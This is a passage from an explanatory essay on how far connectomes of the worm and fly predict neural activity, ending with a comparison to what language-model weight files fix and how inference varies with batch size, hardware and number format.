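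The worm's wiring has many such routes. Its 188 head neurons have about 3,250 direct connections, or about 17 per neuron, including connections with only a single contact. If these connections were spread evenly, each pair of neurons would have one or two routes of exactly two steps.

The weights can absorb only so much, because the experimenters also stimulated neurons like Q, and a weight of 0.5 from Q to R would predict a response that they would not have seen. Shuffled wiring also offers about as many indirect routes as the real wiring, but a model using it reproduced the recordings much less well. So absorption is unlikely to explain most of the model's success, although it could still explain its success with particular pairs such as RID and URX. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine says in The Transmitter's article that researchers cannot tell where the model's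 causality comes from. He suggests testing the model on a part of the connectome that biologists understand well, such as the sensory system.

The failure of the extra connections is also hard to interpret. They would have helped if extrasynaptic signals were strong, consistent between worms, and impossible to imitate with synapses. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", which would mean that extrasynaptic signals are not very strong overall. But Creamer points out that they may be very important for individual connections, and that variability between animals could hide part of their contribution. For example, a peptide signal that occurs only in hungry worms would look like noise in a model fitted to many worms at once. The team plans to measure the flow of peptides directly with optical sensors.

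The evidence so far suggests that the worm's wiring predicts its activity poorly when modellers fill in the missing constants with standard assumptions, but is a valuable constraint when they can fit those constants to recordings. Creamer and colleagues' model needed recordings of the worm's responses to supply the signs and strengths of the connections, so it is not evidence that a connectome alone is enough to predict activity.

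Neither approach accounts for changes in the animal's state. A linear model with fixed weights can't represent a neuromodulator that alters those weights, or the two stable levels of activity that Morrison and Young gave their crawling neurons. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) argues that connections averaged across trials can't explain changes in behaviour over seconds to minutes, partly because a worm can learn within a single trial. The 2026 review *Connectomes* similarly describes a connectome-based simulation as a twin of the wiring in a single state, not of the living brain.

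Better data could help separate these explanations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that researchers usually study connectivity or activity separately, and calls for datasets that combine both with behaviour. It also proposes mapping 100 worms to find out how much their wiring varies, and making a more precise map of the gap junctions.

### Modules and hubs

Even if individual connections are hard to interpret, a wiring diagram might still show the overall organisation of the nervous system. Biologists often look for modules (groups of neurons with similar patterns of connections) and hubs (neurons with unusually many connections), and assume that both are related to function.

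*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the connectome of the worm's head with its signalling network, the functional connections from the stimulation experiment. The same algorithm divided the connectome into 20 modules and the signalling network into 6. The two divisions had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Forcing both networks to have the same number of modules lowered the score to 0.002 with 6 modules each and 0.014 with 20.

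The exception was the pharynx, whose neurons formed a module in both networks. It has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, so any method would probably have identified it as a module. Even so, its neurons exchanged more signals with other modules than expected from their wiring.

The hubs of the two networks did not match much better. Sixteen neurons had at least 25 functional connections each, but only two of them, AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward crawling, were also hubs in the wiring. Across all the head neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of wired connections and its number of functional ones was just 0.22. The signalling network also has no clear direction, whereas the wiring runs mainly from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons.

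Uneven measurement could account for some of the mismatch. Neurons that the experimenters measured more often tended to have more functional connections, with a correlation of 0.71. Dvali and colleagues argue that the hubs have more connections than uneven measurement would explain, but weak connections of rarely measured neurons are probably missing from the data.

These results are compatible with the success of the connectome-constrained model. Suppose a neuron has a single synapse, onto a partner that connects to 20 others. The wiring diagram shows one outgoing connection, yet activating the neuron could affect 21 neurons, so its number of synapses is not a direct measure of its influence. A network of direct connections can therefore generate a signalling network with quite different hubs and modules, and a model that tracks signals from neuron to neuron could predict both correctly.

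### Whole-worm models in 2026

Several recent projects try to model all or most of the worm's nervous system, but few undergo a test as direct as predicting the effect of stimulating a particular neuron.

Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, simulated the 279 neurons outside the pharynx. They treated the synapses of 26 GABA neurons as inhibitory and nearly all others as excitatory, then stimulated simulated neurons and grouped those whose voltages rose and fell together. The groups depended strongly on gap junctions. Neurons for crawling mostly fell into distinct groups, while those for sensing chemicals and touch were spread across several. The main findings also held when they used gene activity to predict which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. The groups are a useful prediction, but they come from simulated voltages, and the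 simulation relies on the same kind of assumptions about constants as the simulation that Randi and colleagues found to agree poorly with real responses.

Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, proposes adding the missing kinds of signal through a model that combines electrical, synaptic, monoamine, peptide and hormone layers in a mixture that varies over time. A linear model adds the effects of all routes between two neurons, whereas this one gives each route a total score and keeps only the highest. If one route scores 5 and another 2, the result is 5, not 7. Each of the five networks that Valverde-Albacete analysed then reduces to a few dominant feedback loops. Some of these match well-known circuits, although this is a weaker test of the model than predicting new recordings.

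Other researchers have tried to reproduce the worm's movement. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, by Zhao and colleagues, which connects detailed model neurons to a three-dimensional body. The model covers one kind of behaviour and is not a complete copy of the worm's nervous system. OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate the animal, uses a model of all 302 neurons. Its design document *DD002* (2026) sets a target of simulated movement within 15% of laboratory measurements.

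Realistic movement would not necessarily show that the neural model is right. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's motion from recordings of its neurons, using a model that leaves out the connections between them. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats each neuron's activity as depending only on what the worm is doing.

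The choice of test also affects whether the real wiring seems to matter. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage on various tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real ones. Creamer and colleagues' shuffling test instead compared how well different wirings predict the worm's own activity, so the two results don't contradict each other. There is no strong reason to expect a worm's nervous system to be good at tasks the worm never faces.

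In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that makes no biological sense. They connected a worm connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have supplied what the connectome could not, and we can learn nothing about either animal from the realistic walking. Shuffling the connectome is a useful check for this problem in other models. If a model's fitted parts alone account for its performance, shuffling the wiring should make little difference.

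## Predicting function from wiring in the fly, and what the theory says

Creamer and colleagues needed recordings from worms to fill in what the worm's wiring doesn't specify. Some modellers of the fly have instead used knowledge of what a circuit does. Part of the fly's visual system, for example, detects motion. If only a few values of the missing constants would let this circuit detect motion, then training a model of it on that task should find roughly the right ones, without any recordings of neural activity.

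### A model trained to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to predict neural activity from wiring in the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes signals from the eye. The optic lobe consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye. The team pieced together the wiring of 64 cell types from partial reconstructions and repeated it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

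Each model neuron follows the single-voltage equation, with no gap junctions and a release function that outputs zero for negative voltages. Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting level, and all connections from one type to another share a sign and a strength per synapse.

| Quantity | Distinct values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, $N$ | 2,355 | Connectome |
| Sign, $s$ | 604 | Mostly gene activity, with guesses for a few cell types |
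| Strength per synapse, $a$ | 604 | Training |
| Time constant, $\tau$ | 65 | Training |
| Resting level, $R$ | 65 | Training |

There are 65 time constants for 64 cell types because one very large neuron, CT1, has two parts that behave almost independently.

Training therefore had to set 734 numbers. A network of about the same size in which any neuron could connect to any other would have around 2.2 billion. Much of the reduction comes from assuming that all columns are alike, which alone leaves about 3 million. The rest comes from the connectome and the assumption that connection strength is proportional to synapse count within each pair of cell types.

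The researchers showed the model clips from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion at every point is known, and adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error in the model's estimate of that motion. A second, smaller network (the decoder) computed the estimate from the neurons' activity. It received only the activity at the present instant, so the simulated neurons, not the decoder, had to detect motion by comparing one moment with another. Because more than one set of numbers might work, the team trained 50 models.

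They then compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light appears and others when it disappears. Biologists know which response 32 of the cell types have, and the median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32. The model with the lowest error on the motion task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect the motion of bright edges and T5 neurons that of dark edges, and that the cells supplying their main input do not respond more strongly to any one direction.

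In the best models, T4 cells detect motion much as they do in the fly. Excitation from the centre of the cell's receptive field arrives quickly, while inhibition from one side arrives late. An edge moving in the preferred direction triggers the excitation before the inhibition can cancel it. An edge moving the other way crosses the inhibitory side first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and weakens the response.

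The abstract presents these as predictions from "experimental measurements of only the connectivity". The team used no recordings of neural activity to build the models, but they supplied more than wiring. They determined the sign of each connection from data on transmitters and receptors. For instance, R8 photoreceptors probably release both acetylcholine and histamine, so the team made each R8 connection inhibitory if the receiving cell had a histamine receptor and excitatory if it did not. They also specified the circuit's function.

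### Which predictions depend on the wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues removed these ingredients in turn to see which predictions got worse. Models with the full wiring and signs but random constants still accurately predicted the preference for light or dark, but they were bad at predicting which cells are selective for direction and which direction each of those cells prefers. Trained models given the connections between cell types, but not between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly. Models given the connections between individual cells, but not the synapse counts, predicted direction selectivity correctly but not the preferred directions.

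The preference for light or dark was predictable as long as the model had the correct signs for its connections. Light excites the photoreceptors, which inhibit the cells they contact, so those cells prefer darkness. A cell that they inhibit in turn prefers light. Connection strengths matter little unless several routes to the same cell conflict. The perfect score on 32 cell types therefore depends largely on the signs, which came from gene data, not synapse counts. Direction selectivity is a better test of the whole method because it depends on where a cell's inputs come from and when they arrive.

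Even with the wiring, the signs and the task, the solution was not unique. T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), downward motion (5.316) or no direction (5.357). The correct group had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below the downward group's. In the downward group, two cell types that inhibit T4 from opposite sides, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording from T4c would be enough to rule out the wrong groups, which would also settle the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

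A low error on the task is weak evidence that a model resembles the fly. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a control network that kept the connected pairs of cell types but not the connections between individual cells, the synapse counts or the signs. They trained it to detect motion, pruned it to the same number of connections as the fly model and trained it a little more. Its error was 2% lower than the fly model's, so a network can do the task well without the fly's detailed wiring. This does not mean that the fly's wiring is bad for detecting motion, because the control could adjust its connections more freely. The detailed wiring did matter for a different result, the prediction of what individual neurons do.

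It is less clear how far such predictions extend to other properties and cells. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from connectomes. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning (which angle of line or edge a cell responds to) but surprisingly poor for the size of the area a cell responds to. Strong inputs also had a disproportionately large influence on a cell's responses. A model that treats a connection of ten synapses as exactly twice as strong as one of five may therefore give too much weight to weak connections. Thomas Clandinin says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that simulations based on a connectome may offer a "sketch" of what a brain area does, but are not useful at a finer resolution.

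### Teachers and students

The T4c example raises the more general question of how many neurons one has to record before a connectome determines what the others do. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this question with pairs of simulated networks in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.

1. One network, the teacher, stands for the brain. Its wiring and the properties of its neurons are all fixed.
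2. A second network, the student, has the same wiring as the teacher. It lacks the properties of the individual neurons, such as their biases and gains (a gain is the factor by which a neuron scales its input).
3. The researchers adjust the student's neurons until the student matches the teacher in some respect.
4. They then compare the activity of the two networks in neurons that they did not use for the matching.

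If the student only has to perform the same task as the teacher, its activity often doesn't match the teacher's. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran concludes that a connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task.

This can happen in a very small network. Suppose an input of 1 reaches an output neuron through two intermediate neurons, A and B, and every connection has a weight of 1. The task is to produce an output of 1. In the teacher, A has a gain of 0.8 and B has a gain of 0.2, so the output is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A student with these gains swapped also performs the task perfectly, but the activity of both intermediate neurons differs from the teacher's.

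Recording from A alone resolves this. If A's activity is 0.8 and the output is 1, then B must contribute 0.2. We can conclude this only if we know the wiring, because otherwise B might have an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 0.1, or no connection to the output.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same pattern in much larger networks, including two based on real connectomes: a circuit for movement in the fly larva and the adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. When the student had to match the activity of a few recorded neurons, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance, whereas a student without the connectome failed to predict it.

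The number of neurons one needs to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the size of the circuit. In the fly's compass, activity forms a single bump that moves around a ring of cells, so a few numbers describe the activity of the whole circuit however many cells it has. A circuit of the same size with more varied activity would require recordings from more neurons. The theory can also identify the neurons most worth recording.

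This is encouraging for anyone with a connectome and a limited number of recordings, and it fits the results from the worm. But the teacher in these experiments is a simulation, and the student is given its exact wiring. A real brain has gap junctions and neuromodulators that the student's equations may not include, and its connectome contains errors. A real brain might therefore require more recordings than the theory suggests, and no number of recordings would help if the equations were badly wrong.

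### Why sparse wiring constrains function more than dense wiring

A list of connections rules out more when few of the possible connections exist. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they could look up the true activity of every unit. Each network had six hidden layers of equal size, usually 128 units, and the team varied the proportion of possible connections that existed. They then gave a new network the same connections and signs as each original, trained it on the same digits, and compared the activity of corresponding units.

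The median correlation between corresponding units fell from 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections to 0.38 when they had 80%. Although the two networks performed the same task with the same wiring diagram, most units had substantially different roles in the dense case.

One reason is that denser networks have more unknown connection strengths. At 10% density, a unit that could receive input from 128 others has about 13 connections whose strengths training has to find. At 80%, it has about 102, and many more combinations of strengths will work.

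A second reason is that dense wiring hardly distinguishes one unit from another. In a fully connected layer, every unit has the same partners, so two units with the same sign could swap roles and the network would still fit the wiring diagram equally well. In a sparse network, each unit has its own set of partners, so it usually cannot take over another unit's role without new connections.

The disadvantage of dense wiring disappeared when the researchers also supplied rough connection strengths. They multiplied each true strength by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and trained the new network to keep its strengths close to these values. The correlations were above 0.9 at every density. Estimates of connection strength that are off by up to 50% can therefore be very useful.

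The fly model lies somewhere between these two cases. Synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, but not how those compare with connections between other types. The wiring is also sparse, with only 604 of the 4,225 possible pairs of types (14%) connected. Lappalainen and colleagues attribute their success to both the known relative strengths and the sparse wiring.

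All of this assumes that the modeller knows the task. Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2018), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, point out that nobody has a credible idea of the task for most circuits, especially those far from the senses and muscles. They asked what the wiring alone could rule out if the neurons might respond to their inputs in almost any way. Their model neuron has only a few fixed properties. For example, it cannot fire again immediately after a spike, inputs stop affecting it after a certain time, and it returns to a resting voltage without input.

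Some wiring diagrams provably rule out certain computations, whatever their neurons are like. But any feedforward network (one without loops) also provably has an exact equivalent whose longest path from input to output has just two steps. If neurons are as flexible as this equivalence requires, we cannot infer anything about what a circuit can compute from its number of stages. Real neurons are much less flexible, so real wiring can be informative, but only in combination with some knowledge of the neurons. The fly model's 65 shared time constants and simple release function are strong assumptions about its neurons.

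### Testing the real wiring against shuffled wiring

Like Creamer and colleagues, other modellers test whether wiring matters by comparing a connectome with null wirings (shuffled or rewired versions of it). Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, argues that the answer can depend on how the modeller sets the constants that the connectome leaves open, and compares three ways of doing so:

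- **Shared settings.** The modeller adjusts the constants until the real wiring works, then uses the same constants for the null wirings.
- **Separate tuning.** Each wiring gets the constants that suit it best.
- **Tuning within the data.** Each wiring gets the constants that suit it best among those that are consistent with independent measurements.

Shared settings can favour the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. If a modeller keeps only the settings in which the real wiring scores well, some of them will be settings in which it was merely lucky. When the scores of both wirings follow the same bell-shaped distribution, Liu shows that the expected false advantage is

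$$\text{bias} = \sigma\,(1-\rho)\,\lambda$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores across settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of the two wirings, and $\lambda$ is a factor that grows as fewer settings pass. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the false advantage is 0.04 if half of the settings pass and about 0.09 if only a tenth do. Liu confirmed the problem by labelling one shuffled connectome "real" and comparing it with other shuffles of the same kind. With shared settings, the one labelled "real" came out ahead on average for all six kinds of shuffle.

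Liu then tested several claims about the fly using two models. The first covers the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells represent smells and connect to output neurons. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment and weaken the synapses of active Kenyon cells. The model learns 60 smells in sequence, and its score is the proportion it still classifies correctly at the end. The second covers 155 neurons of the compass, and its memory score measures how well the bump of activity keeps its position in darkness. The table gives the score of the real wiring minus that of the null.

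| Feature that the null wiring disrupts | Shared settings | Separate tuning | Tuning within the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs (identities shuffled across subtypes) | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Compass wiring (whole circuit rewired) | +0.72 | about +0.6 | No suitable data |

The advantage of separate dopamine pathways holds up under all three methods, and the compass result holds up under the two that Liu could apply. Across 400 settings of the compass model, the real wiring kept a bump in 42%, and fully rewired circuits never did. Shuffling the connections of only one cell type left a working bump in 5% or 10% of settings.

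Even the compass result depends on how many parameters can vary. Liu varied only six constants for the whole circuit. In work by Yad and Nabila that Liu cites, training a separate gain for each neuron allowed a compass with shuffled wiring to store a heading, though not as a bump on a ring.

The Kenyon-cell result reverses depending on what share of the active Kenyon cells belong to a subtype called α′β′, which makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In the model, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful for learning than those of other Kenyon cells, so the real wiring does worse as their share of the active cells rises. Shuffling the cells' identities mixes the outputs of the subtypes, so the share hardly affects how well the shuffled wiring learns. A modeller who adjusts the constants until the real wiring learns will therefore end up with a low share, where the real wiring does better than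 the shuffled one. But α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells, and in that range the shuffled wiring does better.

Imaging of real flies suggests a share of about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring met Liu's criterion for learning in only 1 of 120 settings, compared with 34% of settings for the shuffled version. Real flies learn smells with the real wiring, so this result is not evidence that the wiring is poor. The model must be missing something, perhaps feedback that treats the subtypes differently, and Liu treats the reversal as a flaw in the model. The reversal also shows that tuning each version separately, the usual remedy for an unfair comparison, is not always enough.

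Liu also tested the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, using a connectome rotated by 180 degrees. With the same constants, the rotated network detects motion just as the original does, except that everything is turned around. Liu calculated that a suitable decoder can bring its error to 5.36, close to the 5.25 for the real wiring. With shared settings and the original decoder, its error was 7.01. A connectome with its spatial pattern scrambled scored 5.74, and a network that always reports no motion would score 5.77. The test therefore ranked a nearly equivalent wiring below a damaged one. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated wiring still ranked below the scrambled one.

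Creamer and colleagues' shuffling test avoids this criticism. They refitted their worm model for each shuffled connectome and scored it against recorded activity, which a network cannot match just by performing a task well.

### The larval connectome without fitted constants

Another way to avoid unfair tuning is to fit nothing. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) simulated the 2,825 neurons at the core of the fly larva's brain, using the same simple response for every neuron. Therianos compared this simulation with 1,000 rewired versions in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections and its total outgoing weight.

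Most of the network's overall behaviour did not depend on the exact wiring. The rewired versions reproduced about 96 to 98% of three properties: how strongly the network amplifies its input, how many independent patterns it can carry, and how close it is to linear. Amplification matches partly because the rewiring preserves quantities that help determine it.

The exact wiring mattered much more for where activity went. When Therianos fed input into a small set of neurons, it spread to 20% of the core in the real connectome and 67% in the rewired ones. Rewiring that also preserved the number of connections between each pair of cell classes gave 39%. The connections between classes therefore explain only part of the confinement. The difference was greatest for the Kenyon cells: 6.5% became active with the real wiring and 95% with the class-preserving rewiring. Lappalainen and colleagues likewise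 found that connections between cell types were not enough to predict neural activity.

Therianos also reports that the larva's Kenyon cells at first seemed to spread smell signals over more dimensions than in any of 30 rewired versions. But this was true only of the best of three runs, and their average was well within the range of the rewired versions. Picking the best run creates the same kind of false advantage as keeping only the settings in which the real wiring works.

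These results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured whether sensory input reaches a fifth of a living larva's brain. The simulated activity stayed confined across various input strengths, overall gains and assignments of excitatory and inhibitory signs. But Therianos did not give different neurons different time constants or thresholds, so realistic differences between cells might change how far the activity spreads.

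### Simulations of the whole fly brain

With the complete map of the adult brain, researchers have started to simulate all of it. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that combines the connectome with transmitters predicted from the microscope images. According to The Transmitter, simulating a sugar taste caused activity in neurons already known to help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the behaviour. This is a success for a model with so little information about individual cells. But taste is a favourable case, because the route from the sugar sensors to the muscles is probably short and the experimenters knew which neurons to stimulate and which behaviour to look for.

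Two projects from 2026 go further. Cho, Kang and Kim trained a network based on the whole connectome on cognitive tasks designed for humans, and Minnick and colleagues connected a simulated brain and nerve cord to a body. Both compared the real wiring with rewired versions that preserved each neuron's number of connections. According to Liu, neither tested whether the result would hold with different values for the unmeasured constants, and Minnick and colleagues used the same published constants for the real and rewired versions. Their results may well be correct, but using the same constants for both makes it hard to tell how much of any advantage comes from the wiring.

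Whole-brain models also lack features missing from the connectome, such as electrical synapses. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus are developing markers that could add these to fly connectomes, according to The Transmitter.

John Tuthill of the University of Washington notes in the same article that most published models have predicted simple functions that biologists already understood from recordings. Predictions about less familiar cells would be a harder test. Lappalainen and colleagues offer several. For example, their models suggest that the cell type TmY3 detects motion even though it receives no input from any known motion detector, which would make it part of a second motion pathway alongside T4 and T5.

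## What artificial weights fix and what they leave to code, inputs and hardware

Lappalainen and colleagues had to find 734 numbers by training because the fly's connectome does not contain them. An artificial network's weight file contains all the corresponding numbers, but running the network also requires code, settings and inputs that the file leaves out.

### A test for a full specification

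A record fully specifies a system if anyone with the record and a stated interpreter can recompute every intermediate state and output for any input. The interpreter is the program or set of equations that turns the record into a computation. It has to be explicit because an unstated interpreter could supply whatever the record lacks, making any record look complete.

Even a long list of recorded questions and answers could not cover every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could receive about $10^{45}$ different texts of just ten tokens. A weight file can cover all of them because it holds the numbers used to calculate each answer instead of the answers themselves. Olah similarly argues that programmers can understand ordinary software because its code is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do.

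Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to the program's memory. A program compiled for one kind of processor usually won't run on another. Mistakes can be harder to notice with a neural network, because the wrong code will often run the weights without an error and compute something different from what the network was trained to compute.

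### One layer of a language model

Most of today's chatbots are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of similar layers. A simple version works like this:

1. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The network uses this number to look up a row of its embedding table, which gives it a list of values $x$ for the token.
2. The layer rescales the list. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every value by the root mean square of the list, then multiplies it by a stored value. The list (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so with stored values of 1 and 0.5 it becomes (0.85, 0.57).
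3. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, using the stored tables $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Another stored table converts the result, and the layer adds it to $x$.
4. The layer rescales the list again, multiplies it by a large table, applies an activation function, multiplies by a second table and adds the result to $x$.
5. After the last layer, an output table turns the final list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

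The weight file contains the tables and the normalisation values. The code defines the operations, and a configuration file usually supplies further details, such as how many "heads" a transformer splits its attention into. Each head calculates its own shares $\alpha_{ij}$. A $W_Q$ that produces 4,096 numbers per token could serve 32 heads with 128 numbers each or 64 heads with 64 each. The table has the same shape in both cases, but the outputs would differ.

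The network's output also depends on its activation function. For a total of −1, a function that turns negative values into zero gives 0, while a smoother one called SiLU gives −0.27. Many models also mark a token's position by rotating its $q$ and $k$ through an angle that grows along the text at a rate set in the configuration. With the wrong tokenizer, the network would look up the wrong row for almost every word.

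A weight file alone, like a connectome, therefore doesn't fully specify a computation. The practical difference is that a developer chose the network's number of attention heads and activation function and wrote them down.

| Where | What it contains | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Embedding table, attention and other tables, any biases, normalisation values | Usually a different function |
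| Code and configuration | Order of operations, number of heads, activation function, position scheme, tokenizer | Usually a different function |
| Run-time settings | Temperature, random seed, number format, batch size | A different choice of token, or slightly different scores |
| State | Text so far, stored keys and values, saved memories, results from tools | A different input to the same function |

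The temperature $T$ controls how a program chooses the next token from the scores $z$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of choosing token $v$. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. The program picks a token using a random number generator, whose seed (starting value) determines the numbers it produces. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

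Programs store some state, such as the keys $k_j$ and values $W_V x_j$ of earlier tokens, to save time, but could recompute it from the text. They can't always reproduce the result of a web search, because the same search may return something else tomorrow. A chatbot that uses tools can therefore pass the test for a full specification only if we count the tools' results as part of its input.

### The same prompt a thousand times

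At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test of this. The company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

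The variation comes from rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can also depend on the order of addition, and a network adds thousands of products at a time. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one scores higher. The program then feeds the chosen token back into the network, so the rest of the text may also change.

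Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel hardware isn't the cause of the variation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. Many people had blamed the hardware because a graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores, and the total would vary unpredictably if the GPU added the cores' results in whatever order they finished.

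The more important cause is the batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and its code divides the sums differently depending on the number of requests. To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The other rows should make no difference, but some of the results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of products as large as a million.

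A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users. Someone who knew all the requests in each batch could predict the result exactly, so the variation only looks random to the user.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the three operations that add up many numbers (RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the new code and 26 with the standard code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar method for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

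### Different hardware and number formats

Fixing the order of addition within one setup doesn't guarantee the same text on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They used BF16, a common format that keeps two or three significant digits, as well as FP16, which keeps about three, and FP32, which keeps about seven.

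The effect was largest for models that reason at length before answering. For one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation fell from 1.04 points in BF16 to 0.12 in FP32.

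Yuan and colleagues show a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Changing the number format alone can have a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs within each format were identical.

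They traced the differences to near-ties between the scores of the top two tokens. In one set of 100 mathematics problems, 59 answers diverged. The median gap between the two scores was about 0.00001 where the answers diverged, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied in BF16. The median gap was 5.9 at comparable points in the answers that agreed.

Different text can still give the same result. When Du and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-3B write programs, 26.2% of the programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. On mathematics problems, however, switching formats changed whether the model's answer was correct 19% of the time.

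### Why the weights are not to blame

In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the outputs became identical without any change to the weights. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32. This makes the arithmetic more precise without adding information to the stored weights. If the variation in outputs came from missing parameters, neither approach could reduce it.

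The weights, code and configuration define a function in exact arithmetic, and each combination of hardware and settings approximates it. To reproduce an output bit for bit, engineers must also record the number format, hardware, software versions and batch sizes, all of which they can write down. A synapse's conductance, by contrast, must be measured before a neuroscientist can record it.

A company may not have recorded the batch sizes for a past conversation, so an investigator might be unable to generate the same text again. But if the text survives, the investigator can run it back through the network and recompute the activations at every token. The recomputed values will usually differ from the originals only by small rounding errors, because the tokens are now fixed and those errors can't change the text.

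Small errors can matter more during training. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, often uses one program to generate text and another to update the weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the two programs rounded differently and nothing corrected for this, but ran smoothly when their arithmetic was identical. So the order of addition can also affect which weights a developer ends up with, although the finished file still records them exactly.

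### Many files for one function, many functions for one connectome

With the code and configuration fixed, each weight file gives exactly one function from inputs to scores. The reverse is not true, as the earlier example of doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it showed. It works because the activation function $f$ that turns negative totals into zero satisfies $f(cz) = c\,f(z)$ for any positive number $c$. If $w$ is the weight into the unit, $b$ its bias and $v$ the weight out of it, then

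$$\frac{v}{c}\,f(cwx + cb) = v\,f(wx+b)$$

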